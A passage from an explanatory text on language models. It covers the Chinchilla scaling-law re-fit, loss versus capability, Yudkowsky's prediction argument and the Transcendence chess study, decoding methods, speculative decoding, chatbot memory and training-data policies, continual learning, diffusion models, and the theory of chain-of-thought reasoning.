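This is the point where making the model 1% larger and adding 1% more text would help equally. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 on the left and 0.046 on the right, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Under the formula, the best ratio was about 70 tokens per weight, but the team had used 20, in line with two other methods in the same paper.

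Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from one of the paper's charts by reading the position and colour of each dot. They then fitted the formula again and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these constants, both sides of the equation for the best split come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla, which makes 20 tokens per weight close to ideal. They found two causes for the discrepancy. The program that fitted the original constants had stopped too early, which one of the lead authors confirmed, and rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The stated uncertainty was also far too small. They estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

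| Weights | Tokens | Computation | Loss, original constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, which is close to the models they were fitted to. But for the 700-billion-weight model, the original formula predicts a loss slightly below 1.8172, the corrected formula's floor for models of any size. A small change in the fit has therefore raised the supposed limit above the loss originally predicted for a model that companies could build.

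The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* fits the same formula to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and the fitted constants imply a floor of about 1.87. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts poorly for runs much larger than the ones used to fit it, and that the errors grow as the difference in size grows. So E, a fitted constant, is weak evidence about how far prediction can improve, and nobody has measured the true entropy of human writing.

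The ratio of 20 tokens per weight has held up better. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, when α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio hardly changes as computation grows. But it is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train on far more tokens per weight because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, was trained on about 37 tokens per weight.

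### Why a small fall in loss can matter a great deal

A hundred times the computation for a fall from 1.94 to 1.81 looks like a terrible bargain. But the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla was smaller still. The original formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only 0.06 above Chinchilla's, and on a sample of ordinary web pages the measured difference was about 3.5%. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. (The two models also differed in some details of training, so size and text may not account for all of this.)

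A model can get much better at a particular skill while its loss barely falls, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most of them have little to do with that skill. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and 10 of them are the answers to hard calculations. A poor model gives the right answers a probability of 0.1, and a good one gives them 0.9. The loss on each of those 10 tokens is 2.2 lower for the good model, but the average over the text is only 0.022 lower.

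Many tasks also require a series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore greatly increase the success rate on long tasks.

A fall of 0.1 in the average loss could come from a better grasp of algebra or from knowing more football results, and the average doesn't show which. A company can use a scaling law to predict roughly what loss it will get for its money, but not which abilities will come with it. So the floor E limits how well anything can predict human text, but it doesn't limit ability. A predictor close to the floor would have to be extraordinarily good at everything that makes text predictable.

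### Text, computation and capability in 2026

Chinchilla's training text came from a collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia. Training used only about a fifth of the news but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. Such figures imply that the collection held about 2.4 trillion tokens, of which only some 4 billion were from Wikipedia. By one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model with 1 trillion weights would need 26.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion weights would need 292 trillion, nearly 20 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

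Developers can't get more good human-written text on demand, so they reuse the best of it, filter more carefully, and train on text that models have written. Better text can partly make up for having less of it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work suggesting that the ideal number of tokens per weight is lower when the text is better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how much text their latest models use, so outsiders can't tell how close these companies are to running out.

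They don't publish the computation used for pretraining either, though the supply of chips gives some idea of what is possible. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the computation for the largest pretraining runs grew at that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about five years. Pretraining computation could easily grow more slowly, because reinforcement learning and answering users require the same chips.

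Zvi reports in the weekly newsletter *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time, and has suggested using perplexity to track progress and help pace it. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of 6.9, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens each time, and a loss of 1.81 gives 6.1. Perplexities from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same test text and account for differences in tokenizers.

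Most people care more about what models can do. Epoch AI, the institute behind that newsletter, combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using at least four for each model. The scale is arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that only the distances between models are meaningful, so a model with a score of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with 80. Scores can also shift by a few points whenever Epoch recalculates the index.

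The index gives a rough picture of how size alone affects capability. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5-Coder models in six sizes in September 2024. In Epoch AI's table, the version with half a billion weights scores 87, and the versions with 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion score 102, 107, 113, 116 and 119. The margins of error are wide, often ten points or more, but the scores rise with each increase in size, and the gains generally shrink. Factors other than size also matter. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scores 115 with roughly a ninth of the weights of Llama 2 70B, which came out a year earlier and scores 114.

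The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since then, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, but only 6 for models without such reasoning. This comparison makes pretraining look slower than it is, because companies had moved their best efforts elsewhere, and the last record among non-reasoning models was set by GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

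The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it made its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained base as its ordinary model V3. R1 scores 140 and V3 scores 133. The seven-point difference came from training after pretraining and from longer answers, and it equals about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

The newest scores are above the earlier trend. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues give Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. The earlier trend of 14 points a year, starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, would have reached only about 168 by November. According to Zvi in *AI #195*, GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable's score. Two or three models are too few to establish a new rate, but there is no sign of a plateau in the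 index.

The index is based on benchmarks, and ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Whether human text sets a human ceiling

People often argue that a model trained to predict human writing can at best equal the humans who wrote it, because it learns by imitation and a perfect imitation of a person is only as clever as the person. If this were right, larger models would approach human ability and then stop improving.

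Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He asks whether predicting every next word on the internet could take more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. To write the entry "3233, 53, 61", the list's author only had to pick 53 and 61 and multiply them. A predictor sees 3233 first and has to factor it to give "53" a high probability. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply the primes easily, but no one knows a fast way to factor the product on an ordinary computer.

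Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A chemist sees what colour a solution turns and writes it down, while a model has to work out the colour from the description of the experiment. A novelist may spend a week on a sentence that a model has to predict with one forward pass per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human. There is no special value of the loss at which a model becomes as good as a person and further improvement stops being useful.

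He is right that the task has no human-level limit, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will do it well. How much a model learns depends on its size, its text and what gradient descent can find. Lists of factored numbers are a minute share of the internet, so learning to factor would barely reduce the average loss, and training puts little pressure on the weights to do it. Critics of the essay also pointed out that people face tasks without a human-level limit too. A brain could always get better at predicting what will happen next in the world, but human brains still ended up at human level.

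A more practical objection is that even a model that could play brilliant chess might not do so, because it has learned to continue games as people do. In a game between two beginners, the accurate prediction is a beginner's move, so a model that predicts better will imitate mediocre play more closely.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with real chess games. They trained small transformers, with 50 million weights each, on records of games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without seeing a board or being given the rules. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another only on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third only on games by players rated up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at several levels of strength.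 A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. They did so only at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable option almost every time. The advantage disappeared when they picked moves in proportion to their probabilities.

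To see why, suppose that in some position each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. A model that predicts these players perfectly gives the good move a probability of 0.4. If it draws its moves from those probabilities, it plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do. If it always picks the most probable move, it plays the good move every time. This is in effect a vote among thousands of players, which the good move wins because the mistakes are split six ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a perfect predictor that draws from its probabilities can never beat the best of the experts it learned from, while one that picks the most probable option sometimes can. In real games, most of the advantage came from a small number of positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced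 the chance of winning.

The vote doesn't correct a mistake that most players make, so the model makes it too. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its training games. A rating of 1500 is also ordinary for a regular player on the site. The experiment refutes the claim that a predictor can't exceed its sources, but it doesn't show one exceeding the best humans or finding a kind of move that none of its players ever made.

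The most relevant evidence for that comes from mathematics in 2026. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reports that an OpenAI system produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the mathematics behind particle physics and the subject of a famous open problem. Physicists affirmed a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *AI #196*, Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

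Some caution is warranted because OpenAI chose the physicists itself and hasn't released the 1,147-page written proof. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the original problem, which takes particular care when the question comes from physics. The Riemann proof also had a human co-author, and it is hard to divide the credit between that person and the model. Still, no human had written either proof for a model to copy. If either proof is correct, a system first trained to predict human text has done something that generations of mathematicians tried and failed to do.

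The model probably didn't reach these results through prediction alone. Companies also train their strongest models on problems whose answers a program can check, and this rewards correct solutions even if no one has ever written them down. The results are therefore strong evidence that language models, as companies now build them, aren't limited to human-level performance. They are much weaker evidence about how far pretraining alone could go, and the chess models remain the clearer test of that.

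## How an answer is generated token by token

To turn the probabilities from a forward pass into an answer, ordinary software around the network runs a loop:

```
context = system prompt + conversation so far
repeat
    probabilities = forward pass over context
    token = choose one token, using probabilities
    add token to the end of context
until token is the stop token, or the reply reaches its maximum length
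```

The stop token is a vocabulary entry that marks the end of a reply. Example replies in instruction tuning end with it, so the model learns to give it a high probability where a good reply would finish. A reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes.

### Choosing a token

The simplest way to choose the next token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. After "the cat slept", with scores of 2 for "on", 1 for "all" and 0 for "the", it picks "on" every time. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It picks "on" about two times in three, so the same question can get different answers each time it is asked.

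Temperature adjusts how random the sampling is. The software divides every score by the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps between them:

| Temperature | on | all | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy choice. Manning's *Transformers*, a chapter of an introductory book, gives 0.7 to 0.8 as typical defaults and recommends lower values for factual tasks.

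Greedy choice doesn't necessarily find the most probable text. Suppose the first token could be A, with a probability of 0.6, or B, with 0.4, and the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy choice takes A because it is the more probable first token, even though the best text starting with A has a probability of 0.18 and the best one starting with B has 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts and extending all of them. According to *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021), beam search suits tasks such as translation, where the source text tightly constrains the output.

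For stories and other open-ended writing, the most probable text is often bad. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that methods that maximise probability produced bland, incoherent or repetitive text. Sampling from the full distribution also worked badly, because the models of the time assigned unreliable probabilities to very improbable tokens. Suppose that at each point in a text, 99,000 tokens in the vocabulary would be wrong, and each has a probability of only 0.0000002. Their combined probability is nearly 2%, so a 200-token reply would contain about four of them on average.

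The paper's solution was nucleus sampling. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold, sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones. With a threshold of 0.9, "on" and "all" make up the set, since 0.665 + 0.245 = 0.910. Their new probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and "the" can no longer occur. The size of the set depends on the context, ranging from perhaps a single token after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*? Charles" to hundreds after "My favourite food is".

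### Why reading is faster than writing

Reprocessing the whole text for each new token would waste a great deal of work. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, the first pass would process 1,000 tokens, the second 1,001, and so on, for a total of 624,750. But because of the causal mask, the keys and values at earlier positions never change, so the software stores them in a KV cache. After the prompt, each pass processes only the newest token, and the total falls to 1,499.

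The cache takes up memory. In a model with the dimensions of the 2017 decoder, each of the 6 layers stores a 512-number key and a 512-number value for every token. That is 6,144 numbers per token, or over 600 million for a context of 100,000 tokens. The cache saves time but adds no information, because the software could delete it and compute it again from the text and the weights.

A chatbot can read a long document in a few seconds and then take a minute to write a summary. The network can process many of the document's tokens in parallel, as it does in training, but it needs a separate pass for each token of the summary, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory every time. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that when a chip serves one or a few users, moving the weights and the cache takes far longer than the arithmetic. In the report's comparison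 of two versions of Gemma 4 on the same chip, a step that processed 256 tokens took only 3.2 times as long as a step that processed one.

Companies use the chip more efficiently by processing many users' requests together, so that the chip fetches the weights once and uses them for everyone's next token. This lowers the cost per user, but each user still waits for one pass per token.

### Speculative decoding

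A single user can get a faster answer if the large model checks several tokens at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes how to do this without changing what the model is likely to write. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then processes the whole draft in one pass and computes its own probabilities at every position.

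The software goes through the draft from left to right. Let q be the small model's probability for a drafted token and p the large model's. The software keeps the token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise keeps it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

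For example, after "the cat slept", the small model might assign a probability of 0.800 to "on", 0.110 to "all" and 0.090 to "the". The large model might assign them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

- The small model drafts "on" 80% of the time, and the software keeps it with probability 0.665/0.800. So "on" survives 66.5% of the time and gets rejected 13.5% of the time.
- The software always keeps "all" and "the", which the small model drafts 11% and 9% of the time.
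- After a rejection, only "all" has a positive p − q, so the replacement is always "all". Its total is 11% + 13.5% = 24.5%.

The result is 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, exactly the large model's probabilities. This works for any small model, though a worse one has more of its tokens rejected.

If the software accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the draft has g tokens, one pass of the large model yields on average

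(1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and g = 5, this is 3.69. The price is about 63% more arithmetic, since the large model also processes tokens that the software then throws away. In one example, a sentence of 38 tokens took 9 passes of the large model. On a translation and summarisation model with 11 billion weights, Leviathan and colleagues measured a speed-up of two to three times.

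The gains in 2026 are of similar size. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, measured EAGLE-4, a recent drafting system, at 1.9 to 3.2 times the speed of ordinary generation for a single request. They made it 9% to 21% faster by drawing the random numbers for the acceptance test before drafting. If the small model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the random number is 0.1, the software keeps the token as long as the large model gives it at least 0.05, so drafting further ahead makes sense. If the random number is 0.9, the large model has to give the token at least 0.45, so preparing alternatives is a better use of time.

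### What a conversation leaves behind

Generating text doesn't change the weights, so nothing of a conversation remains in the model once the software deletes the context and its cache. One copy of the weights usually serves many people, so a change made for one of them would affect the others. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests also apply only to one exact set of weights, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing this certification is a greater drawback of updating the weights than the computation required.

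One reason chatbots still appear to learn is in-context learning. For example, if a user mentions a peanut allergy, the chatbot may leave peanuts out of every recipe for the rest of the conversation. This lasts only as long as the sentence about the allergy stays in the context. If the conversation gets too long, the software may drop that sentence along with the rest of the oldest text.

If the chatbot also avoids peanuts in a new conversation the next week, the product has probably saved a note and inserted it into the new context. OpenAI introduced such notes in ChatGPT in April 2024. At first the software wrote them only after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and notes like that one soon went out of date. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to use information from past chats that it had not saved as notes. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades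 ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from those chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, if a user turns off the reference to chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. OpenAI can delete this information because it is stored separately from the weights.

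In retrieval, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's context. This can make the model seem to have learned yesterday's news or a company's new holiday rules, although its training may have ended a year earlier and the information comes only from those passages.

Training on logged chats changes the weights only in a later version of the model. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers or its API. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training.

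Anthropic used to train on Claude users' chats only if they opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that users have had to opt out since September 25, 2025. Under the new terms, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if they refuse. It doesn't use deleted conversations for future training.

Even if a company trains on the conversation about peanuts, the next model is unlikely to retain who has the allergy. That conversation is a tiny part of the training data, and OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in that data. The next model might get slightly better at adapting recipes for everyone.

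### Models that update their weights during use

Some experimental models change their weights during use. In test-time training, the software adjusts the weights to fit a particular input before the model answers, and usually discards the adjustment afterwards. Lasting changes are harder to make because the model has to learn new material without losing what it learned before.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training text. The model reads a passage and writes a list of the passage's implications, called a self-edit. The software trains the model on both by adjusting a small set of added weights, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model writes five self-edits for each passage, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write edits like the one that led to the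 best answers.

They tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, using passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions:

| Training text | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| Passage and self-edits, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and self-edits, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

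Training on the passage itself had almost no effect, while training on several restatements of it helped a lot. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the small model wrote slightly better training text for itself than the much stronger GPT-4.1 did. Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains.

SEAL also chose training settings for visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. A model with 1 billion weights solved 72.5% with the settings it chose, compared with 20% before it learned to choose them and none without a weight update. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

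In SEAL, a model improves its own weights by training on text it wrote, but only within narrow limits. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model chooses only the training data and settings, while the update procedure stays fixed. During reinforcement learning, SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it learns from. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing five self-edits for each of 50 passages takes two to three hours if the tests run one after another. When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse.

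Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Averaging over a large batch of text protects against it during pretraining, but an update from a single passage lacks that protection.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model forgets as it is trained on new facts. They work at Baseten, a company that sells services for running AI models. They invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on 20 of them, one after another. They then asked it about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training had repeated each fact in just two formats, and 46% when it had used 24 varied examples per fact. With the relevant fact in its prompt, the original model answered 91% correctly, though under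 more lenient grading.

How much the model forgot depended mostly on the training data for the later facts. In a separate experiment, the team taught the model one fact and then ten others. The model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact when the later ten were taught with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they were taught by repetition. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Even when a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, a sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. So forgetting sometimes means that the model can no longer use information that is still partly in its weights.

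*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the prompt without changing the weights. It improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, so changing only the context doesn't prevent forgetting. The only method that ended at or above its starting score in all three subjects trained each new version of the model to stay close to the previous version's predictions. Limiting change in this way helps a model remember, but also makes it harder to correct. Methods of this kind were slow to replace outdated facts, and reinforcement learning did better.

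The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) finds that mixing old training data with the new is the most reliable remedy for forgetting, and that changing only a small part of the weights also helps. Mixing in old data makes each update more like ordinary training, and therefore slower and more expensive. These experiments used small models, and it isn't safe to assume that larger ones forget less. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that learns from feedback during deployment, cites research in which forgetting got worse as models grew. For now, a company that wants its chatbot to remember a user's allergy is much better off saving a note than updating the model's weights.

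### Models that don't write from left to right

Text diffusion models generate many tokens at once and then revise them. Developers train such a model by replacing some of the tokens in real text with random tokens or blanks and training the network to predict the originals. To generate text, the model starts with only random tokens or blanks and improves them over several passes. At each position, it can use information from the tokens both before and after.

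DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining a Gemma 4 model, works on blocks of 256 tokens and finishes each block in about 12 passes. In an example from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, both models had to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and state the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 first wrote −1, then reached −25 in its reasoning and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 while filling in the reasoning, so its finished text gave the correct answer at the start.

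This example shows what revision can do. On benchmarks, DiffusionGemma is faster but less accurate than the model it came from. The table also includes Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 | Mercury 2 |
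|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

Gemma 4's speed includes speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same weights, which recovers most of the points it loses on AIME when it uses diffusion. Part of that loss may come from its shorter diffusion answers, which leave less room for reasoning. Mercury 2 beats Gemma 4 on two of the three tests, so diffusion models don't necessarily score lower. But Inception Labs hasn't published Mercury 2's size, and Google measured its speed over the internet on unknown hardware.

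A diffusion model fills several positions at once, so within a single pass, the choice at one position can't take account of the choices at the others. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are both likely, the model can produce "New Angeles" and has to repair it in a later pass. With few passes, some errors remain, and DiffusionGemma occasionally gets stuck on something like "the the the". More passes help. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a type of model that can blank out its own tokens and try again. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 steps raised its score for resemblance to human text from 0.40 to 0.66, compared with 0.76 for autoregressive generation. But using thousands of steps gives up the speed that makes diffusion attractive.

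The speed advantage also depends on how many requests the chip is handling at once. Diffusion uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle while the chip fetches weights, and a busy chip has little idle power. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 began to produce more text in total than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests, though the team hadn't yet optimised DiffusionGemma for heavy use. Companies with many users therefore have less reason to switch. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still describes autoregressive models as the dominant kind. DiffusionGemma itself is partly autoregressive, because it generates long answers one block at a time and adds each finished block to the context before starting the next.

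## What step-by-step reasoning adds

Each forward pass runs through the same number of layers, whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a problem from a mathematics olympiad. A model that has to answer at once gets a single pass after reading the question. A model that first writes 500 tokens of working gets 500 more passes, and each one can use the results of those before it. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. Inference-time compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a model uses while answering.

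Writing out the steps matters because information moves through the layers in only one direction. In a 26-layer model, attention in layer 5 can use what layer 4 computed at earlier positions, but no layer can directly use the results of a layer above it. Those results can reach lower layers only through a written token, which is chosen using the output of layer 26 and becomes new input for layer 1. All 26 layers can then work on it.

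### Tracking a ball under cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row at positions 1 to 5, with a ball under the cup at position 1. Someone then makes eight swaps, and the model has to say where the ball is. With written steps, it can produce this:

| Positions swapped | Ball is now at |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 |
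| 3 and 4 | 2 |

To write each line, the model needs only the ball's last position and the next swap. This small lookup is no harder after 8,000 swaps than after 8.

Without written steps, the next token has to be the final "2". The network can combine swaps in pairs instead of spending one layer on each. The first two swaps together move whatever was at position 1 to position 4, whatever was at 4 to 3, and whatever was at 3 to 1. One round of pairing turns eight swaps into four such rearrangements, a second round leaves two, and a third leaves one. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. So a deep network could in principle handle quite long games in a single pass, but its number of layers is fixed, and a long enough game would need more rounds than they allow. Mathematicians know a shortcut that needs only a fixed number of rounds for three or four cups, but they know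 of none for five or more, and most believe that none exists.

### What theorists have proved

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write before answering. For an input of n tokens, they get the following:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
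| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with a very small working memory |
| About n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cup game |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided the circuit's size doesn't grow too fast with the input. The five-cup game belongs to NC¹, a class that lets the depth grow slowly with the input, as the number of pairing rounds does. Nobody has proved that NC¹ contains anything outside TC⁰, though nearly all specialists think it does, so the claim that one pass can't solve the cup game at every length rests on that conjecture. P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's length. How much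 written steps help depends heavily on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal couldn't name a problem for which a logarithmic number, about ten steps for a thousand tokens, would help.

Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume an idealised transformer. Its numbers become slightly more precise as the text gets longer, its attention gives equal weight to the best-matching tokens and none to the others, and it rescales vectors in a slightly unusual way. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

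Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, apply similar theory to two kinds of school mathematics problem, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. The problems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, like hours on a clock. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer of fixed depth can't give the answers directly unless its size grows enormously with the length of the problem. But a transformer with five layers can write out a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any length, one operation at a time. Feng and colleagues explain this by the model's "effective depth", which grows with the number of written steps because each step feeds into the next.

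The researchers also trained small transformers on these two tasks and two others. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on worked solutions solved all four tasks and also worked on problems longer than those in their training data. This is better evidence than the proofs alone because gradient descent found suitable weights, although people had supplied the method in the examples.

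*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a more general theorem, that T written steps are enough to work through any circuit with T gates. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A system that can do this is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any calculation a computer can.

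Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated universality with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a Lag system, a type of machine from 1963 that works on a string of symbols. At each step, it matches the symbols at the front of the string to a rule, adds that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. Anything stored in the string therefore returns to the front. The researchers built a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules, wrote a system prompt for it, and found that Gemini applied every rule correctly under greedy decoding.

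In this setup, Gemini acts as a lookup table with 2,027 entries. The memory is a string of unlimited length. The decoding procedure moves the context along that string and adds each new symbol to the end of the string, instead of directly after the text the model has just read. Whoever writes the starting string supplies the program. A laptop with unlimited memory would also be universal, but it couldn't prove theorems until someone had written the software. A trained model has to find its own method, within a limited context, and one wrong symbol can spoil everything that follows. Universality therefore rules out the objection that next-token prediction is too simple for complex calculations, but we can't use it to predict which problems a given model will solve.

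### Accuracy and computation

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, made long chains of thought a standard feature of leading models. In *How Well Does RL Scale* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a chart OpenAI published with o1, in which a hundred times as much inference-time compute raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Ord says that many other models and tests show a similar rise, though some curves flatten earlier.

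On that curve, every tenfold increase in computation adds 30 points, so adding 10 points more than doubles the computation required. A straight line on such a chart can look like steady progress even though each gain takes more computation than the last. The line can't stay straight because scores stop at 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that the full curve is S-shaped.

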